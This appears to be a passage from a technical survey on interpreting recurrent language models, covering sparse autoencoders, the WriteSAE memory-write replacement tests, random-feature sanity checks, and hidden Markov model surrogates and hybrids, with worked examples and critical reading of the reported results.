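if     d ≥ (T/ε²) × log(n V_n / γ)
then   loss with text vectors ≤ loss with counts + |w_0| √( ε + (1/m) log(1/δ) )
```

T is the length of the longest text, n is the length of the longest word group counted, and V_n is the largest number of distinct groups of any one length. w_0 is the weight vector of the best classifier on the counts, m is the number of training texts, and γ and δ set the probability that the guarantee fails. The proof works because the compression nearly preserves the dot products between texts. A classifier trained with a squared penalty on its weights is a weighted sum of its training texts, so its scores depend only on those dot products.

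An LSTM can compute these text vectors. If every gate is fixed at 1 and the candidate value is the word vector, the update is h_t = h_(t-1) + v_t, so the final state is just the sum of the word vectors. To handle word pairs, the LSTM also needs space to store the previous word's vector. The proof uses a simplified LSTM whose gates and candidate value need not pass through a sigmoid or tanh.

Arora and colleagues call this a low-memory LSTM because the bound depends on vocabulary size only through a logarithm. The bound is still large in practice. For texts of 200 words and ε = 0.1, T/ε² alone is 20,000, while the LSTMs discussed so far have at most a few thousand units.

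A trained LSTM may not store word counts, even though a proof shows that an LSTM can. The sentiment networks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied kept about 90% of their variance in two or three directions, which leaves little room for a record of every word. Training did not reward them for preserving words that do not affect the predicted sentiment. The character model of *War and Peace* also failed to keep a usable record of recent words, although such a record would have improved its predictions.

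The accuracies on sentiment, in per cent, also suggest that good text vectors do more than preserve counts:

| Representation | Stanford | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of words | 80.7 | 88.3 |
| Counts of words and pairs | 80.9 | 90.0 |
| Sum of trained word vectors | 84.6 | 89.2 |
| The same, with pairs | 85.5 | 89.4 |
| The 4,096-unit LSTM with the sentiment unit | 91.7 | 92.2 |

The theorem guarantees only that text vectors will nearly match the counts, but on the short Stanford texts the vectors do about four points better. A likely reason is that similar words have similar vectors, so what a classifier learns about "great" also partly applies to "superb". The LSTM does better still, which the theory does not explain.

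### Learning the dictionary as well

We cannot run the same decoder on a trained LSTM, because there is no known matrix A. What a word adds to the state depends on the gates, and therefore on the words before it. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary from many recorded states instead. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) gives the general form, which with an L1 penalty is

```
z    = max(W_enc h + b_enc, 0)
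ĥ    = W_dec z + b_dec
loss = |h - ĥ|² + α (z_1 + z_2 + ... + z_F)
```

The encoder turns a state h into a code z of F non-negative coefficients, and the decoder rebuilds the state as ĥ. The columns of W_dec form the dictionary, and researchers call each one a feature. If b_enc is negative, the encoder applies the positive half of soft-thresholding. Unlike ISTA, the autoencoder computes the code in a single step. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest coefficients.

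The dictionary usually has many more features than the state has coordinates because, under the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions.

Learning the dictionary creates a new source of error. Suppose a network stores "sun" and "sand" along two perpendicular directions, and the two nearly always occur together. Coding them separately gives an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature of length 1 pointing halfway between them gives a penalty of 1.41 and reconstructs the state equally well. The training loss is therefore lower with a "beach" feature that the network itself does not use.

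Most autoencoders for recurrent language models take as input the vectors that a layer produces. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) trained one on the residual stream of Mamba-130m because no robust public autoencoder existed for the model's middle layers. It compared the features with those of a small transformer, Pythia-70m, by recording where each feature was active in a text of 10 million tokens. The Mamba autoencoder had 12,288 features for 768 coordinates, while the Pythia autoencoder had 32,768 for 512, so differences between the two sets of features may come partly from the autoencoders. The paper acknowledges this but argues that the grouping of features in Mamba is too distinctive to be explained by the number of features in each autoencoder.

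Autoencoders of this kind do not decode the recurrent state that the model carries to the next token.

### Replacing a single memory write

Young built WriteSAE to decode the matrix state itself. The method appears in a single-author preprint from May 2026, and no one seems to have replicated it independently.

The matrix that Gated DeltaNet writes at each token, b_t k_t v_t^T, has rank 1, so all its rows are multiples of a single row. An ordinary autoencoder would flatten the 128 by 128 state into a list of 16,384 numbers and learn features of that length. WriteSAE gives every feature, or atom, the same rank-1 form as a write, p r^T, so an atom needs only 256 numbers. This form also lets an atom replace a write.

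Young trained the autoencoders on states of Qwen3.5-0.8B recorded across 5,000 web passages. Each head's dictionary had 2,048 atoms, of which at most 32 could be active at once. In the main example, head 4 of layer 9, only 316 atoms were ever active on the validation text. One of them responded to delimiters next to list numbers, and another to fragments of newly introduced names.

The replacement test has four steps:

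1. Run the model to a token where the autoencoder is active, and choose the atom with the largest coefficient a.
2. Subtract the model's own write from the state and add a p r^T instead.
3. Let the model continue, and measure how far its final output probabilities have moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes.
4. Repeat the run with the write deleted and nothing in its place, and again with a random atom multiplied by the same a.

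The learned atom changed the output less than deletion did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions in layers 1, 9 and 17. At 89.5% of positions, the learned atom changed the output least and the random atom changed it most. Young chose head 4 because its atoms separated most clearly into two groups, but the other heads in layer 9 gave similar results, with an average of 89.3% over the 15 heads that could be tested. In Mamba-2-370M, where the atoms have a different shape to match that model's writes, the learned atom did best at 88.1% of 2,500 positions.

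#### How much does an atom restore?

An atom can have a lower error than deletion and still be a poor replacement for a write. Suppose the model writes (3, 5) under some key, and a later query with that key should return (3, 5). Deleting the write makes the query return (0, 0), an error of 5.83. An atom that returns (3, 4) has an error of 1, and one that returns (0.6, 0.8) has an error of 4.84. Both beat deletion, but only the first is a reasonable replacement.

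The median KL divergences show how much the atoms restored:

| Layer | Learned atom | Deletion | Random atom | Share of deletion's effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 27% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 63% |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 29% |

In layers 1 and 17, most of the damage remained. One atom in layer 9 shows especially clearly how weak the test is. Its direction had almost nothing in common with the model's writes (a cosine of 0.01), yet it did better than deletion at about 94% of its positions. When Young enlarged it to the size of a real write, it did 13 times as much damage as deletion.

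The size of the damage from deletion is also uncertain. In one analysis, deleting a single write changed the model's most likely next token at well over half of the positions. In another, deleting the writes wherever any atom of the larger group was active raised the loss by only 0.005 bits per token. These results are hard to reconcile, which matters because the replacement test uses the damage from deletion as its baseline.

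A test on one atom gives better evidence that the model uses what the atom describes. Young removed the atom's contribution at 150 positions where it was active. The log probability of the token it most affected fell by a median of 0.116 nats, which lowers the token's probability by about 11%. Adding the same pattern at 150 positions where the atom was inactive made no significant difference.

#### The formula for output changes

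Young also derived a formula for how an atom written at one token affects the score of a candidate word at a later one. It multiplies three quantities: how much of the write remains after the decay gates, how well the atom's address matches the later query, and how strongly its content points towards the candidate word. For layer 9 of the small Qwen model, the formula accounts for 98% of the variance in the measured changes.

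That figure probably overstates how well the formula predicts. The main text says the formula has no fitted parameters, but according to an appendix, the first quantity was fitted to the measurements separately for each combination of prompt, atom and word. When Young used the formula to choose new edits, it predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between predicted and measured sizes was only 0.16.

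Larger edits could steer the model's text. For words that the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, Young wrote a direction into the state at three consecutive tokens, at three times the usual size. The target word then appeared in all 300 continuations, compared with a third of those without the edit. Over all four groups of target words, the rate rose from 8.3% to 25.0% of 1,200 trials, so every success came from this one group. Young computed the direction from the model's output weights rather than taking it from a learned atom, so the result shows that the state can be steered but provides little evidence about the dictionary.

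#### Where WriteSAE fails

The replacement test did no better than chance in three other models:

| Model | Positions tested | Atom beats deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 4,851 | 92.4% |
| Mamba-2-370M | 2,500 | 88.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 600 | 48% |
| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion parameters | 395 | 48.3% |
| RWKV-7, 1.5 billion parameters | 6,591 | 45.3% |

The RWKV-7 result comes from a version of the test that rescales each atom to the size of the real write. Parts of the paper describe better results than these numbers show. According to its conclusion, atoms also beat deletion in RWKV-7, and according to an appendix, atoms beat deletion more than 89% of the time across all sizes of Qwen3.5.

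Poor training does not explain the failure in the 4B model, because its autoencoder rebuilt the state with a smaller error than the 0.8B model's did. Young concludes that rebuilding the state and matching individual writes become separate goals in larger models, and proposes training directly on matching writes. The separation is sharper in DeltaNet. In one of its heads, the few atoms that resembled writes matched them almost perfectly, with a median cosine of 0.997, but replacement still failed. DeltaNet has no decay gate, so its state accumulates writes, and Young suggests that the atoms captured this accumulated history rather than the latest write.

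The special shape of the atoms also mattered less than expected. For comparison, Young trained an ordinary flat autoencoder and reduced its output to the nearest rank-1 matrix. In layer 9 of the small Qwen model, the flat autoencoder won at 91.36% of positions and WriteSAE at 91.25%. The matching shape did help in Mamba-2, where the flat autoencoder won at 76.30% of positions and WriteSAE at 82.85%.

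The most serious problem for interpretation is that the atoms depend on the training run. When Young retrained the autoencoder from different random starting weights, fewer than 1% of atoms had a close match (a cosine above 0.9) in the other run, although the number of atoms that resembled writes was fairly stable. A label such as "the delimiter atom" therefore describes one autoencoder and may not describe a part of the language model.

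Different atoms can still describe the same information. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the same plane as (0.7, 0.7) and (-0.7, 0.7), although no direction in one pair is close to any in the other. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* studies how the learned atoms depend on the starting weights in five types of autoencoder. If only the plane is reproducible, researchers should base their claims on it.

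### Do autoencoders beat random features?

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good scores show that an autoencoder has found a network's real features. Its experiments used transformers, but the question applies equally to recurrent models.

The first test used artificial data in which the correct dictionary was known. Each signal had 100 coordinates and was a sum of about 20 features drawn from 3,200 random directions. The autoencoders had the correct number of features and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions; one of these, BatchTopK, found three of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps exactly k coefficients for every signal, found 99.9% of the true directions.

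When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. A dictionary that rebuilds the state well could therefore still lack a feature for a rare construction.

This was a hard test. In the theory that Arora and colleagues use, the number of measurements needed to recover k active features out of N grows in proportion to k ln(N/k). Here that expression is 20 × ln 160, or about 102, and the signals had 100 coordinates, so even a decoder that knew the dictionary might struggle to recover every code. But TopK's success in the simpler setting shows that the data contained enough information to learn the directions.

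Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with versions in which part of the network stayed random, using real activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B. One version fixed the dictionary directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder's weights. A milder version let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

The mild version came close to the fully trained autoencoder on every measure. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained one. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and a second model used the description to predict which passages activate the feature. These predictions were 88% accurate for the mild version and 90% for the fully trained one. In an editing test, the researchers swapped features to change one fact about a city, such as its country, and checked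 whether other facts stayed the same. The mild version scored up to 0.78, while the fully trained one scored between 0.72 and 0.74 at most sparsity levels.

The mild version is not very random, however, because a direction that starts perpendicular to a true feature can turn until its cosine with that feature is 0.6 and still keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point. The strictly frozen versions are a better baseline. They did clearly worse on two measures, explaining only 58% and 60% of the variance and scoring between 0.57 and 0.63 in the editing test. On a third measure, which uses the single most informative feature to detect a concept such as sentiment, random directions and full training both scored 0.70.

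Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders in general. Random features can score well partly because, in a dictionary of 73,728 features, some will match almost any concept by chance. This is the same selection problem as choosing one readable unit from hundreds.

WriteSAE needs a similar check. Its random control inserts an arbitrary atom, which is easy to beat. A stronger control would train the autoencoder with its atoms frozen at random values, so that the encoder could still learn which atom suits each write. If these atoms also beat deletion about 90% of the time, the test would provide little evidence about the learned dictionary.

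### Adding time to the autoencoder

A standard sparse autoencoder codes each token's activations separately. Shuffling the recorded states would not change its loss, even though each state in a recurrent network depends on the one before. Sequential sparse recovery has a term for this dependence, and one could add either of the two versions described earlier to the autoencoder's loss:

```
SISTA-RNN:       μ |W_dec z_t - F W_dec z_(t-1)|²
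L1-L1 network:   μ Σ_n |z_(t,n) - (G z_(t-1))_n|
```

The SISTA-RNN's term made sense for photographs because the previous column could help fill in the unmeasured pixels. An autoencoder already receives the exact value of every coordinate of the state, so the term would pull its reconstruction away from those values.

The L1-L1 network's term compares the codes, and it can correct the error in the three-word example. Suppose the text so far is "sun", with the code (1, 0, 0), and the next word is "sand". The text vector becomes (1, 1), which the ordinary L1 solution reads as 1.43 copies of "beach". With G as the identity matrix, the two readings cost:

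| Code (sun, sand, beach) | Sum of coefficients | Change from (1, 0, 0) | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| (0, 0, 1.43) | 1.43 | 2.43 | 3.86 |

Sparse decoding now selects the correct code, as it does whenever the weight on change is more than 0.4 times the weight on the coefficients. The SISTA-RNN's term cannot distinguish between the two codes, because both reconstruct the same vector, (1, 1).

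A penalty on change assumes that features usually persist. This is true of a paragraph's topic or an open quotation, but not of the current word, which changes at almost every step. If the penalty's weight is too large, the autoencoder will produce smooth, lasting features even where the network's state changes abruptly. Researchers could check for this by shuffling the order of the states before training. If the features look equally persistent after shuffling, their persistence would come from the penalty and not from the network.

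## Can a hidden Markov model stand in for a recurrent network?

A sparse code describes a network's state at one moment, while a hidden Markov model (HMM) also describes how the state changes over time. An HMM assumes that one of a fixed set of unseen states produces each observed item, and that the state then changes at random. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*, fitted an HMM to the hidden states of an LSTM and also built hybrid networks that contain an HMM. The fitted HMM predicted text poorly, and the LSTM part of the hybrid networks remained largely unexplained. Later Markov models of network states matched the network's classifications of roughly nine in ten film reviews, but they needed the network's own states to do so.

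### The forward pass

An HMM with n states has three sets of probabilities. The initial probabilities give its starting state, the transition matrix T gives the probability T_ij of moving from state i to state j, and the emission probabilities give the chance of each symbol in each state. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), which uses HMMs to steer language models, writes the joint probability of the states z and the symbols x as

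```
p(x, z) = p(z_1) p(x_1 | z_1) × p(z_2 | z_1) p(x_2 | z_2) × ... × p(z_T | z_(T-1)) p(x_T | z_T)
```

A hidden Markov model (HMM) with n hidden states and V possible symbols has n² transition probabilities, nV emission probabilities and n initial-state probabilities. The next state depends only on the current state, so the current state is the only information the model keeps about the past.

We see the symbols but not the states, so we have to infer the states. The belief state is the probability of each HMM state given everything observed so far. The forward pass updates it in two steps:

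```
predicted_j  = Σ_i belief_i T_ij
new belief_j = predicted_j × P(symbol | j) / P(symbol)
```

P(symbol) is the sum of predicted_j × P(symbol | j) over all the states, so the new beliefs add up to 1.

Take a reviewer who is in either a positive or a negative state. Each state persists with probability 0.9 and emits its own word ("good" or "bad") with probability 0.8. Starting from even odds, the forward pass gives:

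| Word | Predicted probability of positive | Probability of this word | New belief in positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| good | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| bad | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

In the second row, the prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the new belief is 0.74 × 0.8 / 0.644 = 0.92. If the states never changed, "bad" would exactly cancel one "good", as it does in the running totals that sentiment networks keep, and leave a belief of 0.80. Here the belief falls to 0.56 because the reviewer may have changed state since the earlier words.

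The third column gives the model's score as a predictor. The logarithms of the three probabilities are -0.69, -0.44 and -1.21, so the average log likelihood is -0.78 nats per word. This is the negative of the loss used earlier, so values closer to zero are better.

The forward pass of an HMM is a small recurrent network, since it computes a new vector from the old one and the latest symbol. Each number in that vector is the probability of a named state. The number of states can become very large, because an HMM needs a separate state for each combination of properties it tracks. An LSTM can track ten independent yes-or-no properties with ten units, but an HMM needs 1,024 states and about a million transition probabilities.

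### An HMM fitted to LSTM states

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez trained a two-layer LSTM to predict characters, then, without changing the LSTM, fitted an HMM using its hidden states as observations. Each HMM state emits vectors from a multivariate Gaussian distribution with its own mean and covariance. The HMM therefore groups the LSTM's hidden states into overlapping clusters and estimates how often the network moves from one cluster to another.

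The HMM had 20 states because the first 20 principal components captured almost all the variance in the LSTM's states. That number is hard to justify because the number of directions in which the LSTM's states vary does not determine how many clusters they form. States along a line attractor vary in one direction but may form no clusters, and 20 independent on-off units could produce about a million clusters.

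To fit the HMM, they started from k-means clusters, which group nearby vectors, and then repeated three sampling steps:

1. Draw a whole sequence of HMM states, given the current probabilities.
2. Draw a new transition matrix, given how often each state follows each other state in that sequence.
3. Draw a new mean and covariance for each HMM state, given the LSTM vectors assigned to it.

The first step uses forward filtering backwards sampling. It runs the forward pass and draws the last state from the final belief. It then draws each earlier state in turn, with probability proportional to the belief in that state times the probability of moving from it to the state just drawn. In the "good, good, bad" example, it draws a positive last state 56% of the time. If it does, the second state is positive with probability 0.92 × 0.9 / (0.92 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.1), or 0.99. If it draws a negative last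 state, the second is positive with probability 0.56.

The second step draws each row of T from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose a two-state sequence stays in state 1 eight times and leaves it once. If the prior adds one imaginary transition of each kind, the new row for state 1 is (0.82, 0.18) on average. Draws vary less around this average as the text gets longer.

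Krakovna (2016), in *Building Interpretable Models*, the thesis that includes this work, explains how the fitted HMM predicts text. It builds a table of character probabilities for each HMM state from the training text, then computes

```
P(next character = x) = Σ_i Σ_j belief_i T_ij P(x | j)
```

On held-out Shakespeare text, the 20-state HMM fitted to the LSTM scored -2.74 nats per character, while a 20-state HMM trained directly on the characters scored -2.50. On the Penn Treebank, the scores were -2.58 and -2.28. The HMM fitted to the LSTM did worse than even a ten-state HMM trained on the text, although a trained LSTM's state contains far more useful information than any single character.

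The HMM became worse at predicting characters as training went on, and Krakovna suggests that it was overfitting to the LSTM's state vectors. This is plausible, since the fit depends mostly on how well the HMM describes whatever makes the vectors vary most. A small difference between two vectors may barely affect the fit even if it matters a great deal for predicting the next character.

The form of the HMM may also be at fault. Given its state, the HMM treats each LSTM vector as an independent draw from that state's cloud. But an LSTM with forget gates near 1 changes its cell state gradually, so successive vectors within a cloud resemble each other. The HMM can represent a slowly changing total only as a series of jumps between clouds.

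### Letting a small LSTM fill the gaps

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez also tried the reverse arrangement, in which the HMM comes first. They trained an HMM on the text, ran its forward pass, and gave the resulting belief state p_t to the output layer of a small one-layer LSTM. Leaving out constant terms, the scores for the next character are

```
scores = W h_t + U p_t
```

Here h_t is the LSTM's hidden state, and U has one column for each HMM state. The two parts are combined only at the output, so the HMM does not change how the LSTM updates its state. During training, the LSTM only has to supply what the HMM's predictions lack. The researchers hoped this would allow a smaller LSTM whose units a person could interpret one at a time. In a second design, the joint hybrid, they trained both parts together by gradient descent.

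The table gives log likelihoods on held-out text. The Shakespeare and Linux scores come from the second version of Krakovna and Doshi-Velez's paper. The Penn Treebank scores and the whole first row come from Krakovna's thesis.

| Model | LSTM units | HMM states | Shakespeare | Linux code | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMM fitted to LSTM states | – | 20 | -2.74 | – | -2.58 |
| HMM trained on text | – | 10 | -2.69 | -2.76 | -2.43 |
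| HMM trained on text | – | 20 | -2.50 | -2.55 | -2.28 |
| LSTM | 5 | – | -2.41 | -2.54 | -2.22 |
| Hybrid | 5 | 10 | -2.30 | -2.33 | -2.14 |
| Hybrid | 5 | 20 | -2.26 | -2.25 | -2.06 |
| Joint hybrid | 5 | 10 | -2.21 | -2.37 | -2.08 |
| LSTM | 10 | – | -2.23 | -2.17 | -1.99 |
| Hybrid | 10 | 10 | -2.19 | -2.14 | -1.94 |
| Hybrid | 10 | 20 | -2.16 | -2.07 | -1.93 |
| Joint hybrid | 10 | 10 | -2.12 | -2.19 | -1.94 |
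| LSTM | 20 | – | -2.03 | -1.88 | -1.72 |
| Hybrid | 20 | 10 | -2.05 | -1.87 | -1.72 |
| Hybrid | 20 | 20 | -2.02 | -1.85 | -1.71 |
| Joint hybrid | 20 | 10 | -1.97 | -1.91 | -1.73 |

The HMM helps the smallest LSTMs most. On Linux code, adding ten HMM states to an LSTM with 5 units raises the score by 0.21 nats, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct character rises by 23%. With 20 units the gain is 0.01 nats, and on Shakespeare the hybrid with ten HMM states does slightly worse than the LSTM alone.

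A hybrid also has more weights than an LSTM with the same number of units. Krakovna found that the two perform similarly when they have the same number of weights. On Linux code, a hybrid with 10 units and 20 HMM states has 4,830 weights and scores -2.07, while an LSTM with 15 units has 4,845 and scores -2.03. However, she does not count the HMM's emission and transition probabilities, which add 2,400 numbers for 20 states and 100 characters. Including them makes the hybrid about as large as the LSTM with 20 units, which scores -1.88.

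In the first version of Krakovna and Doshi-Velez's paper, from June 2016, the joint hybrid with 10 units scored -3.02 on Shakespeare, far below an LSTM of the same size. Later versions give -2.12, better than both the LSTM and the sequential hybrid. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez suggest that joint training helps more on small datasets, since Shakespeare has one million characters and the other two texts have five million each. But joint training also beats sequential training on the Penn Treebank when the LSTM has 5 units. The first version also lists a score of -2.74 on Linux code for the HMM fitted to LSTM states, with the same training score as on Shakespeare. Later versions omit that row, so it may have been a copying error.

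All these networks are very small. The best hybrid has a loss of 1.85 nats per character on Linux code, compared with 0.84 for the best LSTM that Karpathy and colleagues trained on the kernel source. Their n-gram model that looked back only five characters had a loss of 1.10. The two studies used different portions of the code, but the gap is too large for this difference to matter much. A method that explains a network with 20 units may not explain one that predicts text well.

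### What the HMM and the LSTM learned

To compare the two parts of a hybrid, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez coloured the text once by HMM state and once by LSTM cluster. They used a hybrid with ten HMM states and 10 LSTM units, and grouped the LSTM's state vectors into ten clusters by k-means. These are the patterns they describe:

| Text | HMM states | LSTM clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare | Spaces; punctuation and the ends of words; some vowels | Spaces; punctuation except commas; some occurrences of "y" and "o" |
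| Linux code | Comments and indentation, separate from other spaces; punctuation and brackets; capitalised variable names | Indentation, separate from comments and other spaces; opening brackets; closing brackets |
| Penn Treebank | Spaces; the marker for unknown words; some vowels and apostrophes | Spaces mixed with some letters; the marker for unknown words mixed with some letters |

On Linux code, the HMM groups comments with indentation, while the LSTM separates them and also distinguishes opening from closing brackets. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez conclude that the HMM and LSTM learn complementary features. For the Penn Treebank, Krakovna adds that the LSTM did not need to learn spaces and unknown words well because the HMM had already learned them.

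Testing that explanation requires a comparison with an LSTM of the same size trained without an HMM. If that LSTM's clusters were just as mixed, the HMM would not be the reason. The thesis includes such a comparison for artificial data but not for text. The descriptions also come from short passages, without a count of how often a cluster breaks its rule.

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez fitted decision trees that predict a single LSTM unit's value from the ten preceding characters. In one tree for Linux code, the main splits test whether particular characters are comment symbols. The researchers report that the 10 units mostly track such characters, and infer that the network spreads this information over several units. These trees cannot detect memory longer than ten characters. If a comment opened 40 characters ago, the tree has to predict the unit's value without the opening mark, using only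 later characters.

Krakovna also used the trees to test whether the hybrid makes its LSTM simpler. She had hoped for smaller trees in the hybrids but reports no significant difference. On Linux code, the average tree size was 17.2 for the units of a 10-unit LSTM, 18.8 for the hybrid with 10 HMM states and 19.4 for the hybrid with 20. On the Penn Treebank, all three averages were between 20.4 and 20.8. She argues that the hybrid's extra weights are still easier to interpret than those inside an LSTM. Each one gives the effect of one HMM state on the score of one character.

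#### When an HMM is the right model

In the thesis, Krakovna also generated data from a known HMM with five states and seven yes-or-no signals. She then made a separate output depend on the hidden state, on the visible signals, or on both. These are the log likelihoods on held-out data:

| The output depends on | HMM | LSTM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | -0.47 | -0.51 | -0.48 |
| Visible signals | -0.59 | -0.53 | -0.53 |
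| Both | -0.56 | -0.56 | -0.53 |

The hybrid performs close to the better model in the first two cases and beats both in the third. Krakovna chose the strengths of the two effects to make the HMM and the LSTM perform differently, so the table shows what a hybrid can do under favourable conditions.

One medical dataset also seems to have been favourable. The task was to detect heartbeats from six signals, such as an electrocardiogram. For a single patient, with the signals left as continuous values, the HMM scored -0.34, the hybrid -0.33 and the LSTM -0.63. The HMM alone scored almost as well as the hybrid, so its ten states explain most of the hybrid's accuracy. An LSTM with 10 units also reached -0.33 when the signals were converted to yes-or-no values. When the researchers tested the models on new patients, using continuous signals, all three scored -0.54.

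### Was the HMM a surrogate?

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez scored every model on how well it predicted the next character. They did not measure how closely the HMM's predictions matched the LSTM's, and two models with equal scores can still make different predictions.

A direct measure would compare the two predictions at each position, for example by the KL divergence:

```
Σ_x P_LSTM(x) ln( P_LSTM(x) / P_HMM(x) )
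```

The tables also give no score for the two-layer LSTM that the researchers fitted their HMM to, so we cannot tell how much of the LSTM's predictive ability the HMM lost.

The HMM in a hybrid is a readable part of the network, not a surrogate for it. When the parts are trained one after the other, the HMM learns from the text first, so its states describe patterns in Shakespeare or C code and would be the same whatever network it later joined. Judging by the table of scores, the HMM seems to matter less as the LSTM grows. Cutting off the belief state in a trained hybrid and measuring the fall in its score would show how much the hybrid relies on the HMM.

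### Markov chains over network states

Later researchers simplified the idea by assigning each hidden state to a definite cluster. The result is an ordinary Markov chain, in which nothing has to be inferred because the cluster is visible at every step. Du, Xie and colleagues, in *DeepStellar* (2019), reduced a network's states to their first k principal components and cut each component into m equal intervals, which gives m^k cells. They then counted the moves between cells:

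```
P(cell A to cell B) = moves from A to B / all moves out of A
```

If the network leaves a cell four times and goes to a different cell each time, each of the four moves has a probability of 0.25. Dividing each of three components into five intervals gives 125 cells.

Du and colleagues judged the chain by how well it helped them find faults in speech and image recognisers. One measure compares two inputs by dividing the number of cells that both visit by the number that at least one visits. For recordings of "This book is about science" and "This book is about literature", it was 0.71 for cells and 0.64 for moves between cells. Using these measures, they detected 89% of the inputs altered to fool the speech recogniser and 97% of those altered to fool the image classifiers. The chain therefore retains some information about how the network processed an input, but detecting altered inputs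 does not show that it can reproduce the network's outputs.

The chain also leaves out the input. If a sentiment network moves from a positive cell to a negative one 10% of the time, the chain records that probability, but not that "awful" causes the move and "the" does not. Its transition probabilities are averages over all the words that might come next.

#### Probabilistic abstraction

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured fidelity in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*. They grouped the hidden states of LSTMs and GRUs by k-means and replaced each text with the sequence of clusters its states passed through, followed by the network's task label. In one film review, the hidden states were in cluster 1 for "film rival live" and in cluster 0 from "fine" onwards.

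They then arranged all these sequences in a tree that counts how often each beginning occurs. If 80 sequences start with cluster a, and 50 of those continue with a and 30 with b, the probabilities are 0.625 and 0.375. This tree is as large as the data, so the algorithm merges two branches when they end in the same cluster and have similar probabilities for everything that follows. The result is a probabilistic automaton, a machine whose moves between states have probabilities. One cluster can become several states if the network tends to behave differently after different histories.

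To classify a text, Dong and colleagues follow its cluster sequence through the automaton and compute the probability of eventually reaching each label. The example review ends in a state that leads to "positive" with probability 0.85. These are the results on two sets of film reviews, in per cent:

| Reviews | Network | Network's accuracy | Automaton's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
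| Rotten Tomatoes | LSTM | 77.5 | 76.0 | 93.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | GRU | 77.3 | 76.3 | 92.0 |
| IMDB, short reviews | LSTM | 84.4 | 82.6 | 95.3 |
| IMDB, short reviews | GRU | 84.2 | 79.6 | 85.5 |

Across these and 16 networks trained on artificial languages, the average fidelity was 94.3%. In a separate comparison on Rotten Tomatoes and IMDB, Dong and colleagues' method reached 89% and 96%, averaged over different numbers of clusters. An earlier method, which kept only the most frequent move from each cluster, reached 64% and 62%.

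High fidelity is easier to achieve here than it sounds because, as Dong and colleagues point out, the automaton's input is the clusters of the network's own states rather than the text. These include the final state, from which the network computes its verdict. With two clusters, the automaton for the GRU has five states: a start, one for each cluster and one for each label. Its prediction then depends only on the last cluster. On Rotten Tomatoes, increasing the number of clusters from two to ten improved fidelity only slightly, so the region containing the final state probably accounts for most of the agreement on these reviews. If sentiment networks keep a running total along a line, as Maheswaranathan and colleagues found, two clusters can be the positive and negative ends of that line.

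A fairer test of how well the automaton describes the process would give it only the words, or give it the network's states for only the first half of a review and have it predict the final classification. Comparing it with a classifier that uses only the last cluster would also show how much the transitions add.

More clusters do help with detecting altered reviews. Dong and colleagues generated reviews that were meant to change the network's verdict. For each review, they divided the automaton's probability for the network's label by its probability for the other label, expecting a low ratio for altered texts. For the LSTM trained on Rotten Tomatoes, a genuine review had a higher ratio than an altered one 57% of the time with two clusters and 85% with ten. But a finer division of the states also shows more precisely how close the final state is to the boundary between the two verdicts.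 The network's own output probability might work just as well, and Dong and colleagues do not report that comparison.

The larger automata are also hard to read. For the GRU trained on IMDB, the number of states grew from 5 with two clusters to 46 with four, 567 with eight and 1,505 with ten, and fidelity sometimes fell as the number of clusters increased.

Other tools use similar abstractions. *DeepSeer* (2023) groups states with a Gaussian mixture, which is the continuous HMM without its transition matrix, and draws the moves between groups as a diagram for debugging. It cites earlier work in which such abstract states matched the network's predictions on 97% of test data. *DeepCover* (2024) uses features of a k-means state machine to predict when the original network will make a mistake, so the surrogate is useful for monitoring the network rather than replacing it. *LUNA* (2023) applies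 this kind of analysis to large language models.

### HMMs distilled from language models

Researchers have recently trained HMMs to imitate large language models, usually to control what the models write. An HMM can compute probabilities about future text that are impractical to compute with a language model. In the two-state example, the probability that "bad" will appear within the next two words after "good, good" is 0.50, and the HMM computes it with only two more steps of the forward pass. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have to consider 2.5 billion pairs. *TRACE Back from the Future* recounts how earlier researchers used such HMMs to make a model include a particular keyword.

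An HMM can be poor at imitating how a network uses earlier text. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) trained an HMM to approximate GPT-2 large, a transformer, and found that the HMM's predictions did not effectively reflect the preceding text. An HMM carries all its information about the past in its belief state, and that information fades whenever the hidden state can change. In the two-state example, a belief of 0.92 would fall to about 0.55 after ten missing words.

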